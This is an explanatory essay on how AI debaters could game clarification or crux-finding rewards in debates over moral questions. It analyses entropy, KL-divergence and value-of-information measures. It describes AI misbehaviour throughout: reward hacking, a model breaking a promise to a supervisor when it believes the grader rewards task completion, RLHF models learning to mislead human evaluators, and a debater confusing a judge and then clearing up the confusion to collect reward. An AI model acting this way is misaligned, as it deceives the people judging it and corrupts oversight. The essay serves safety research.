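# How AI debaters could game rewards for clarity and for finding cruxes

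## What a clarification reward is and what counts as gaming it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that may know more or reason better than the people who check their work. Two models, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. The judge decides who won, and developers use that decision as a training reward, which makes the debaters more likely to produce the kind of speech that won and less likely to produce the kind that lost.

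*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the paper presents as a hypothesis to test. In one example, a debater recommends a holiday in Bali, and the other points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still follow the point. If the hypothesis holds, debaters who train against each other for long enough should find that honesty wins.

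Suppose two AI debaters argue over a moral question, whether the law should allow adults to sell a kidney, with debater A arguing yes and debater B arguing no. After each speech, the judge reports a credence, which is the probability from 0 to 1 that the judge assigns to yes. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described how to turn this credence into a reward. If the judge ends up 75% confident in A's answer, A gets a small positive reward and B a small negative one. The simplest such rule sets A's reward to the final credence minus 0.5 and B's to the negative of that. A final credence of 0.75 gives A +0.25 and B −0.25, and a final credence of 0.5 gives both 0.

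### Why moral questions strain the design

Truth is not part of that rule. The rule makes sense only if judges who hear good debates tend to end up right. Researchers can check this on factual questions because someone already has an independent answer, called the ground truth. Nobody has one for the kidney question. Parts of it are factual, such as whether a legal market would raise the number of transplants, but whether more transplants justify buying organs from people who need the money is a moral question. Moral questions may still have correct answers, but no one can look them up to check the judge's verdict.

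Debate researchers have mostly been frank about this. Irving and colleagues thought it was easy to believe in debate for telling cats from dogs, and easy to doubt it for complex moral questions. They wondered whether anyone could argue people out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Bowman limits his aim to factual questions. Julian Michael, who ran debate experiments with human debaters, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that he does not think an oversight signal for value-laden questions exists. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), reports gains on code and logic problems under some conditions. They would not extend the result to fuzzier subjects without further tests.

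Without an answer key, a reward for winning keeps reinforcing whatever persuades the judge, which will include some good arguments but need not be limited to them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructed its debaters to use persuasive rhetoric alongside logic, never to concede, and to remember that winning was the primary objective. An experimenter can notice when rhetoric starts to mislead on a factual question, but on the kidney question would see only that the debater wins more often. Irving and Amanda Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) described debate as an amplifier that could strengthen a careful judge's reasoning as well as a biased judge's biases. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint of the second effect. When models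 faced moral dilemmas and other contested questions, they tended to pick the side that suited the judge's described character over the side they had favoured beforehand.

### Paying for clarity instead

A clarification reward gives a debater credit for making the question clearer to the judge, or for finding what the disagreement depends on, whichever side wins. Researchers call a sub-question a crux if its answer would change someone's view of the main question, and a double crux if it would change the views of both sides.

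Suppose the judge in the kidney debate starts and finishes with a credence of 0.50, so neither debater earns anything under the rule for winning. But the judge has also learned that the verdict depends on whether a poor seller can freely refuse the money. The judge would move to 0.85 if poor sellers can refuse and to 0.15 if they cannot. The credence is still 0.50 because the judge thinks the two equally likely (half of 0.85 plus half of 0.15 is 0.50). Learning what the verdict depends on is valuable, and only a clarification reward would give the debaters credit for it.

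A clarification reward has three main advantages. It can be given without knowing the correct verdict. It also removes the debaters' stake in one side, so B can concede a point to A and still be rewarded. Finally, it suits questions on which people will continue to disagree. Irving and Askell expected some disagreement about values to survive even ideal reflection, and in those cases the most a debate can do may be to show two people exactly where they disagree.

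A person who knows the crux before deciding also knows what to find out first, as *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) points out. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) treats finding good sub-questions as a skill worth scoring in its own right. For the question of whether the United States will enter a recession within two years, it contrasts a useful crux (will investment in AI data centres stall in the next six months?) with a useless one (will the economy show signs of weakness?), which sounds relevant but which nobody could settle. *CruxBench* scored eight models on 293 forecasting questions by how far the price on a prediction market moved when the answer to a proposed crux came in. Cruxes from the higher-scoring models also helped outside forecasters, on average, to predict the final outcome. So a reward for cruxes can track how useful they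 are, at least where events eventually supply the answers.

A model that proposes a crux in *CruxBench* cannot talk to the traders whose prices determine its score, but a debater that proposes a crux spends the rest of the debate talking to the judge, whose state of mind determines the reward. Much of the trouble with clarification rewards comes from this difference. Even with no way for models to talk to the traders, Dai and colleagues had to close one loophole in advance. They gave unanswerable cruxes a score of zero, because dropping them from the average could have favoured models that asked vague questions.

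For moral questions, the clarification reward is still only a proposal. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on one, so nearly all the evidence about how it would fail comes by analogy from settings that share only some of its features. *CruxBench* has cruxes but no debate and no moral questions. Carro and colleagues staged debates on moral questions but did not train the debaters. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) comes closer, since it trained a model on how well its explanations worked on an independent listener. But it rewarded the probability, above one half, that the listener gave to the known right answer, and a debate about kidneys has no known right answer. Such analogies can show that a kind of failure is possible and that training can produce it, but not how often it would occur in moral debate.

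### What counts as gaming

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems behaving in ways that surprised their makers. In one recurring pattern, a system meets the literal terms of a task but misses its purpose. The paper's example is a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could score well by hiding things in the wrong cupboards.

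A debater games a clarification reward when two conditions hold together:

1. Its conduct earns the reward.
2. The judge does not get the benefit that the reward stands for.

In the kidney case, B could earn the reward without finding the judge's crux. Suppose B says the question depends entirely on whether poor sellers can freely refuse, and sounds so sure that the judge writes down 0.85 if they can and 0.15 if they can't. The record looks exactly like that of the successful debate above, so B gets the reward. A week later the judge reads convincing evidence that poor sellers can refuse freely, but moves only from 0.50 to 0.53, because free refusal was never this judge's crux. The judge was bothered by the idea of treating a body as merchandise, and B's speech drew attention away from that. The judge is worse off than before the debate, having spent a week on the wrong sub-question.

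The second condition is meaningful only if the benefit differs from whatever the reward measures. If "clearer" simply meant that the judge says things feel clearer, nobody could game the reward, because every reward would be deserved by definition. Nguyen (2021) gives the reason to reject that definition in *The Seductions of Clarity*. People use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have looked into a matter enough, so a manipulator who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get them to stop looking too early. The benefit is the understanding itself, which means that the judge can say what the answer depends on and can apply that knowledge to facts and cases the debater did not prepare.

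Judges can gain moral understanding even if moral verdicts have no ground truth. Two judges can both come to see that their view depends on whether someone can refuse freely, then reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the facts. This doesn't fully answer the objection that moral understanding has no ground truth either. Michael suggested that a process for helping people work out what they want should count as a success if they can look back and see that they were mistaken at the start. He granted that someone could be manipulated into thinking this, and he listed the line between edification and manipulation among the open problems. Where that line runs matters for borderline cases of gaming, but not for clear ones, such as a judge who moves by 0.03 when the debate implied a move of 0.35.

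Honest error can be hard to distinguish from gaming. B might sincerely have taken free refusal for the judge's crux. Such mistakes are probably common. When Reber and colleagues asked models to predict which sub-questions their own forecasts would divide on, the answers matched the real points of division less often than a random shuffle of the same items did. In a single debate, an honest mistake that earns reward looks just like gaming. Over many debates, gaming becomes concentrated where it earns reward, while honest mistakes don't follow the reward and sometimes lose it. Training can also turn honest mistakes into gaming, because it reinforces the ones that earn reward.

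Useful simplification also differs from gaming in that the judge does get the benefit. The question "Can a poor seller freely refuse?" combines debt, family pressure and the lack of other work. If the judge later learns about all three in detail and the figure falls only from 0.85 to 0.82, the debater left out nothing that mattered to this judge, and the simplification was useful. If the figure instead falls to 0.50, the shorter question hid what the judge cared about. In many real cases, the judge will get some benefit, but less than the debater is rewarded for.

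### Gaming without an intention to game

Neither condition depends on the debater's intent. Irving and Askell observed that misleading behaviour is not the same as intentional deception, because a system that learns from human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that debate relies on, makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent whatever produced it. If a debater happens to say "this all comes down to one thing" in a few debates and judges reward it, the debater will say it more often, whether or not it is true.

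*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar effect in a related setting. Researchers trained a model on moral dilemmas with a reward that came from the model itself. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, the model moved from exploratory analysis towards flat pronouncements. Its sentences became shorter and simpler in structure, and reasoning backwards with "because" gave way to deriving obligations with "must". The reward favoured words of necessity more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. Across features, the changes in style matched what the reward favoured fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.61, though bullet points became more common despite being slightly disfavoured. The experiment had no opponent and no reward for clarity, and plainer sentences may well help a reader. But it does show that a reward for moral argument can select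 for a manner of speaking, in this case one that sounds as if the matter is settled.

Besides acting from habit, a trained model may act on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. They distinguish it from reward-hacking, which can come from a narrow trick that involves no reasoning about reward, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped. To measure reward-seeking, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles and memos. One copy's documents described a world in which the grader rewards one thing while users or company leaders want the opposite, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. If each copy then does what it was taught the grader rewards, its belief about the grader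 is driving its behaviour.

They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a single training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, showed an average gap of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour on a question of coding style. The gap was 86 points after other researchers had trained the model in a way that taught it to cheat on software tests.

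In a debate, the grader is the judge or a model that imitates the judge. By analogy, a debater trained long enough on a clarification reward could learn to aim for what this judge will accept as clarification, even where that differs from real clarification. This is an inference from the work of Højmark and colleagues, who mostly used short programming tasks. Their finding that the tendency grows with training rests on one run of one model family. A human judge is also far less predictable than a coding grader, so a debater might learn the judge's habits more slowly. But exploitation of those habits would be harder to spot, because a misplaced crux is less obvious than a failed software test.

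## How clarification can be measured, and what each measure pays for

To train a debater on clarification, a developer has to turn "the question became clearer" into a number. The simplest way is to ask the judge how much clearer the question became. A developer could instead compare the judge's credence before and after the debate, work out how much the answer to a sub-question would settle the main question, or check how far a contribution helped towards an answer the developer already has. These numbers are only proxies for clarity, and a debater will learn to raise the number it is trained on, which may not make the question clearer.

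### Asking the judge

Suppose the judge rates how clear the kidney question seems, from 0 to 10, once before the debate and once after. The reward is the difference:

reward = c′ − c

Here c is the judge's first rating and c′ the second. If the rating rises from 4 to 8, the debaters get 4 points. Without the first rating as a baseline, they would get 8 points even if the question had been just as clear to the judge from the start.

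A rating is easy to collect, works on any question, and can capture things that a credence misses, such as whether the judge could follow the argument. But it records a feeling, so Nguyen's warning about the feeling of clarity applies to it more directly than to any other measure. The judge whom B persuaded that the whole question depended on free refusal might well have given an 8, and would have had no reason to revise it until the evidence came in a week later.

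The crudest way to raise a clarity rating is to ask for a high one. The dataset *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) pairs honest responses with responses that exploit a stated scoring rule. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one pair, in which the task is to explain a complex concept and another model will rate the explanation for clarity. The honest response explains photosynthesis in short, plain sentences. The other gives a dense, technical account and adds that it "deserves a high clarity score" because of its straightforward language. The pair illustrates the trick, but doesn't show that judges fall for it or that a model would discover it in training.

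Braun and colleagues also looked for traces of such tricks inside three language models. They fed the models 100 pairs from the dataset, covering 33 ways of cheating, and used 70 of the pairs to find a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the cheating responses. On the other 30 pairs, the pattern ranked a cheating response above an honest one 90–93% of the time. It worked best on absurd-sounding cheats, such as remarks addressed to the judge or strings of jargon, and worst on cheats that read like ordinary text, such as plausible invented citations. A confident claim that a debate "comes down to" the wrong sub-question also reads like ordinary text.

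Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that high ratings don't always reflect substance, in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. Their AI agent handled customer requests that left out important details, and a second, smaller model could ask the customer, simulated by another model, a follow-up question. They trained two versions of the smaller model. They rewarded one when a judge rated its questions as good, and the other when the customer's reply made the customer's true goal easier to predict. Both versions raised the agent's success rate from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail tasks, the kind used in training. On airline tasks, which were not used in training, the version trained on ratings cut the agent's success rate from 14.3% to 8.0%, while the other raised it to 17.3%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the two versions differed by just four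 or five tasks, but the benefit of training on ratings did not carry over to the new setting.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an older and better-known result that has become harder to rely on. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a score that imitates human judgments. The model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training made people approve of the answers more often but hardly made the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to pick evidence selectively or make it up, and to make consistent but untrue arguments.

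In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They thought the bugs might explain much of the result, and when they corrected them in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The increase from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues do not question the more general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

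A rater who sees only the text also cannot tell whether an explanation describes what produced the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a model mathematics problems and a book containing the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. They then had a reward model, which scores responses as a stand-in for human raters, choose the best of up to 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Admissions were rare from the start, so the fall matters less than the fact that selecting for high scores did not make them more common. A clarity rating has the same limitation, because the judge hears what B says the question depends on but cannot see why B chose it. The rating also does not show which features of the response earned it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in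 *RewardExplainer*, make this point about single scores and add that reward models can favour superficial features.

### Measuring the change in credence

A developer could avoid asking about feelings by comparing the judge's credence before the debate, p, with the credence afterwards, p′. One way to do this uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a credence is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

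At a credence of 0.50, entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At 0.90 it is 0.469 bits, and at 0 or 1 it is zero. The reward is the fall in entropy:

reward = H(p) − H(p′)

The debaters receive 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits if the judge moves from 0.50 to 0.90 on the kidney question, and the same amount if the judge moves from 0.50 to 0.10. Treating both answers equally is part of the measure's appeal, but it also means that the measure rewards certainty whether the judge's conclusion is true or false.

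The measure also penalises a debater for raising justified doubts. Suppose a judge starts with a credence of 0.80 that the law should allow sales, and a debater raises a serious difficulty that lowers it to 0.50. Entropy rises from 0.722 bits to 1, so the reward is −0.278 bits. On moral questions, a good argument often leaves people less sure, so a debater would learn to leave such arguments out.

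KL divergence measures how far a credence has moved:

D(p′‖p) = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

It is zero when the credence stays put and positive otherwise, so the debater who brings the judge from 0.80 down to 0.50 now earns 0.322 bits. The two measures can disagree sharply about the same debate:

| Judge's credence, before and after | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
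|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.436 | 0.136 |
| 0.80 to 0.50 | −0.278 | 0.322 |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | 0 | 1.200 |

A judge who moves from 0.20 to 0.80 is exactly as uncertain as before, so the fall in entropy is zero, but the reward under KL divergence is 1.200 bits, the highest in the table. If the judge then went back to 0.20, the reward for that move would also be 1.200 bits. KL divergence rewards movement in any direction and for any reason, which gives a debater an incentive to move the judge more than once.

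Over many debates, the two measures can still have the same average. Suppose the judge again starts at 0.80, and the debate has a two-thirds chance of moving the credence to 0.95 and a one-third chance of moving it to 0.50. The expected later credence is still 0.80. The average fall in entropy is ⅔ × 0.436 − ⅓ × 0.278, and the average KL divergence is ⅔ × 0.136 + ⅓ × 0.322. Both equal 0.198 bits.

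The reason is that the two measures differ only by a multiple of the movement:

D(p′‖p) = [H(p) − H(p′)] + (p′ − p) × log₂((1 − p)/p)

For a judge who starts at 0.80, the logarithm at the end is −2, so the correction subtracts 0.30 from the fall in entropy if the judge moves up to 0.95 and adds 0.60 if the judge moves down to 0.50. If the expected movement is zero, these corrections average to zero. For a judge who starts at 0.50, the logarithm is zero, so the measures agree even in a single debate.

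Expected movement is zero for a judge who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. Such a judge can't expect to be more convinced later, because that expectation would already be a reason to be more convinced now. Real judges may move more predictably. If a practised debater can move a judge from 0.80 to 0.95 every time, the reward per debate is 0.436 bits when measured by entropy but only 0.136 when measured by KL divergence, and the averages won't converge however many debates are held.

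Neither measure rewards the successful kidney debate in the first row of the table, even though a clarification reward is meant to encourage debates like it.

### Which measures match the value of news

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, offer a way to choose among measures of this kind. They call a measure of information valid if it equals what a piece of news would be worth to someone with a decision to make. Suppose the judge has to vote on the kidney law and will vote yes at any credence above 0.50. News that moves the judge from 0.49 to 0.90 is worth something because it changes the vote, but news that moves the judge from 0.51 to 0.90 is worth nothing for this decision, since the judge would have voted yes anyway. Other decisions have other thresholds, so there are many valid measures.

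Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure is valid if and only if it meets three conditions:

- News that leaves the credence unchanged counts as zero.
- No piece of news counts as less than zero.
- The order in which two pieces of news arrive makes no difference, on average, to their total.

KL divergence meets all three. The fall in entropy fails the second, as the move from 0.80 to 0.50 showed. Entropy is still a valid measure of uncertainty, meaning that in some decision it equals what someone loses by not knowing the truth. The proof pairs each valid measure of uncertainty with a measure of information whose average equals the average fall in uncertainty. For entropy, that measure is KL divergence.

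Rewarding plain distance, the size of the gap between the old credence and the new one, breaks the third condition because a debater can earn more by releasing the same evidence in parts. Suppose the judge starts at 0.50 and a debater holds evidence that would settle the question completely. Presented all at once, the evidence moves the judge to 0 or 1, a distance of 0.50 either way. But the debater could first release a part that moves the judge to 0.25 or 0.75, a distance of 0.25, and then release the rest. From 0.75, the judge has a three-quarters chance of moving 0.25 up to 1 and a one-quarter chance of moving 0.75 down to 0, for an average distance of 0.375. The average is the same from 0.25. The two instalments therefore earn 0.625 on average, a quarter more than presenting the evidence all at once.

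This matters for rewards because Frankel and Kamenica also consider how to pay a seller of information. The seller must reveal everything by the end of the second period but may withhold some of it during the first. The buyer never pays a negative amount, and pays nothing when the credence stays the same. Under those rules, the payments that never give the seller a reason to delay are exactly the valid measures of information. Even these payments only make the seller indifferent to timing, because any scheme that strictly rewarded prompt disclosure of some information would also reward delaying other information.

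A debater has more freedom than this seller, who can postpone the truth but cannot invent, distort or leave out anything. A valid measure also can't detect deception, because it calculates the value of a piece of news from the credence the person holds after receiving it. Suppose a debater misleads the judge into raising their credence from 0.49 to 0.90, and the judge switches their vote to yes. Given a credence of 0.90, the switch was a clear improvement, so the misleading speech counts as valuable. A valid measure is never negative for the same reason.

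Frankel and Kamenica show that using KL divergence also means treating the judge as facing a whole range of yes-or-no decisions, with far more weight on those whose thresholds lie near 0 or 1. A move from 0.89 to 0.99 therefore scores 0.117 bits, while a move from 0.50 to 0.60 scores only 0.029. That might suit a judge for whom near-certainty matters a lot, such as one deciding whether a practice should be a crime. It suits a judge who simply has to vote less well, because the debater gets four times as much reward for making a settled opinion more extreme as for tipping an undecided one.

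### Scoring the sub-question

To give credit for the debate that left the judge at 0.50, a measure has to look at what the judge would think in different circumstances. Suppose the judge gives probability q to a yes answer on some sub-question. The credence in the main question would become p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no. The value of information is the average fall in entropy that the answer would bring:

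value = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

In the kidney debate, the sub-question is whether poor sellers can freely refuse. With p and q both at 0.50, p₁ at 0.85 and p₀ at 0.15, either answer would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.610 bits. The sub-question's value is therefore 0.390 bits, so the debaters now receive a reward for finding the crux.

This measure is weak because p₁ and p₀ are the judge's guesses about how it would react to an answer nobody has given yet, and it makes them just after a debater has explained how important the sub-question is. B's false crux produced the same guesses of 0.85 and 0.15, and would receive the same reward of 0.390 bits. When the evidence arrived, the judge moved only to 0.53. If the opposite answer would have moved the judge to 0.47, the sub-question's true value was about 0.0026 bits, and the reward was 150 times too high. A developer can check that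 the two guesses average back to the judge's present credence, as a consistent judge's should, but the guesses for B's false crux pass that check.

The formula has a second problem even when the judge's guesses are accurate. It rewards a sub-question for how much its answer would settle, regardless of whether it is easier to answer than the main question. A debater could propose the sub-question "Would a legal market in kidneys be right, all things considered?", which only restates the main question. Learning the answer would take a judge at 0.50 to 0 or 1, so the sub-question's value is a full bit, the most that any sub-question can have for that judge.

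The measure also doesn't account for what the judge already knew. If the judge already thought before the debate that everything depended on free refusal, a debater would earn 0.390 bits just for repeating the point. The baseline here needs to be the best sub-question the judge could have named alone, so the judge has to be asked before the debate begins.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They call the average fall in entropy "expected information gain", and use "value of information" for the expected improvement in a task's outcome. A question can have the first without the second if it reduces uncertainty but doesn't affect anything the person has to do. Suppose the voting judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.80, and the answer to a question is equally likely to move that to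 0.95 or 0.65. The average fall in entropy is 0.11 bits, but the judge would vote yes either way.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that asks a question only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied between 56% and 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also outperformed an approach based on expected information gain. For a moral question, however, someone would first have to say what counts as a good outcome, which may itself be in dispute. A judge who has to vote could at least say which sub-questions might change their vote.

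### Comparing with a known answer

When someone already knows the right answer, a measure can tell good persuasion from bad. It compares the probability of the right answer, y*, with and without the debater's contribution:

gain = log₂ P(y* with the contribution) − log₂ P(y* without it)

Suppose a speech raises a judge's probability of "yes" on a factual question from 0.50 to 0.80. If the right answer is yes, the debater gains 0.678 bits. If the right answer is no, the judge's probability for it has fallen from 0.50 to 0.20, and the debater loses 1.322 bits. The debater loses about twice as much here by misleading the judge as it gains by informing them.

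Several groups now train models to ask clarifying questions using rewards of this type. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the amount of an operating loss when the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. A good model asks which year the user means. The paper's method, CIGAsk, measures the probability that a fixed copy of a model assigns to the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The difference is the reward for the question. Because the copy never changes, the model in training can't raise its reward by altering the scorer. CIGAsk also limits the reward to between -0.5 and 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so that one extreme reply can't dominate training.

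A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask, and a penalty applies if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or if it asks about a clear one. On a test of questions about financial tables, the larger of the two models asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Before this training, it had never asked. Its score for answer quality rose from 0.581 to 0.795, where 1 is a perfect match.

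Deng and colleagues used a similar formula for the successful version of their customer-service model, with the customer's true goal in place of the answer. They also tried leaving out the second half of the formula, the baseline, so that the reward depended only on how probable the goal was after the exchange, even if it had been just as probable before. The agent's average success rate fell to 12.8%, below the 15.4% it achieved when no one asked the customer anything.

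The reward can be gamed even when the answer is known. Deng and colleagues found that if the simulated customer revealed the goal in reply to any vague question, the model tended to collect the reward without learning to ask good questions. They had to train it with a stricter customer, who gave details only in reply to specific and relevant questions. A debater could similarly be rewarded for saying something empty if, just afterwards, the judge works something out alone or learns it from the other side.

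All of these methods need the correct answer, y*. The user who asked about the operating loss knows which year they meant, and the dataset records it. The kidney question has no recorded answer, and the obvious substitute is the judge's own final credence. Suppose the judge's credence in yes has moved from 0.50 to 0.80. Weighted by that final credence, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits, which is exactly the KL divergence from 0.50 to 0.80. This substitute makes the measure reward movement in the judge's credence again, so a debater who misled the judge to 0.80 would score the same 0.278 bits as one who informed them.

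## Creating confusion in order to be paid for resolving it

A debater can earn a reward for clarity only if something is unclear to the judge. When the judge already understands the question well, the easiest way to earn the reward may be to confuse the judge and then clear up the confusion.

Suppose the judge in the kidney debate starts 0.90 confident that the law should ban sales because buying organs from poor people exploits them, meaning that it takes unfair advantage of people who have no decent alternative. Debater A answers that every employer exploits workers' need for a wage, and nobody wants to ban employment, so exploitation can't be a reason for banning anything. A has switched to a weaker sense of the word, in which exploiting something means making use of it, as a miner exploits a seam of coal. The judge misses the switch and drops to 0.50. In the next speech, A explains that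 the word has two senses and that the judge's worry concerned only unfair advantage. The judge returns to 0.90 and understands the question no better than before the debate.

A was arguing for legal sales, so this ending does nothing for its side. But a clarification reward ignores sides, and A's earnings depend on how the developer scores each speech:

| Reward for each speech (bits) | Blurring, 0.90 to 0.50 | Separating, 0.50 to 0.90 | Total |
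|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.737 | 0.531 | 1.268 |
| Fall in entropy | −0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Fall in entropy, counting only improvements | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Under KL divergence, A earns more for causing the confusion than for clearing it up. An honest debater whose good new argument moved the judge from 0.90 to 0.99 would earn only 0.103 bits, about a twelfth of what A gets for the two steps together. A can also repeat the trick with another word, such as "consent" or "dignity".

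The total for moving a judge from p to r and back has a simple form:

total = (p − r) × [log₂(p/(1 − p)) − log₂(r/(1 − r))]

Both factors are positive if r is below p, and both are negative if r is above it, so the total is positive whenever the judge moves at all. Bigger swings earn more. Taking the judge from 0.90 down to 0.10 and back would earn 5.07 bits, four times as much as going down only to 0.50 and back. Even if the confusion leaves some doubt and the judge recovers only from 0.50 to 0.80, A still earns 1.015 bits.

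A developer could calculate KL divergence just once, between the first credence and the last, so that debaters would get no reward for moving the credence away and back again. But a single reward at the end doesn't show which speeches helped, which is much of what a debater has to learn.

The rule in the last row of the table rewards gains in certainty and ignores losses. A developer might choose it to avoid penalising justified doubts, but it lets A cause confusion without penalty and earn a reward of 0.531 bits each time it clears the confusion up.

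### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the same problem in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that learns by trial and error may take a very long time to reach a distant goal even once, so they added smaller rewards for progress along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they explain that the agent was rewarded for heading towards the goal but not penalised for heading away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

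Klassen gives a small example of the problem. An agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the developer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains a point each time, and an agent that keeps doing it will eventually earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the effect on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They rewarded every move right or down, and the agent became worse at reaching the goal as training went on because it had learned to go round in a loop.

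Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each move from s to s′ by the change:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In a short debate it can be 1, and the added rewards for a debate that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N then sum to:

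[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. In a loop these are the same, so the total is zero. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which behaviour is best. Apart from rescaling, it is also the only kind of change that is safe in every environment, so a developer who uses anything else needs to know more about the environment.

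The fall in entropy has this form, with the negative of the judge's entropy as the potential, which is why A's loop earns zero under it. KL divergence doesn't, because it equals the fall in entropy plus a correction, which is the change in credence times a logarithm that depends on the starting credence. When A moves the judge from 0.90 down to 0.50, the correction is −0.40 × −3.170, or 1.268 bits. When the judge moves back up from 0.50, the logarithm is zero, so the correction is too. The entropy terms cancel around the loop, so its entire 1.268 bits comes from the correction on the way down.

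### Rewards that cancel also stop encouraging clarity

The fall in entropy may still be the wrong reward, because the proof by Ng and colleagues left a gap for tasks that can end in several different states, as a debate can. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the gap with an agent choosing between two final states. One is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the agent gets 110 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so the added reward leads it to choose the worthless state.

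This is because, in the sum above, the starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential depends on its actions. Grześ therefore sets the potential of the final state to zero, which amounts to a last adjustment to the reward that cancels whatever potential the agent has built up.

In the kidney debate, that last payment would equal the judge's remaining entropy. After A's loop, the judge is at 0.90 and the payment is 0.469 bits, so A's total is −0.531 + 0.531 + 0.469 = 0.469. A debater who moves the judge to 0.99 earns 0.388 bits for the fall in entropy and 0.081 at the end, also 0.469 in total. A debater who leaves the judge at 0.50 gets 0.469 too. Because the total is always the same, debaters can't gain by creating confusion or by clarifying anything.

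This doesn't matter for the bicycle, because the agent still has the original reward for reaching the goal, and the shaping only helps it learn faster. But in a moral debate, the clarification reward is supposed to supply the goal itself.

The developer could instead leave the final potential in place. The debater's total reward is then the fall in the judge's entropy over the whole debate, which rewards certainty however the judge reached it. The developer therefore has to choose between this reward and one that gives no incentive to clarify.

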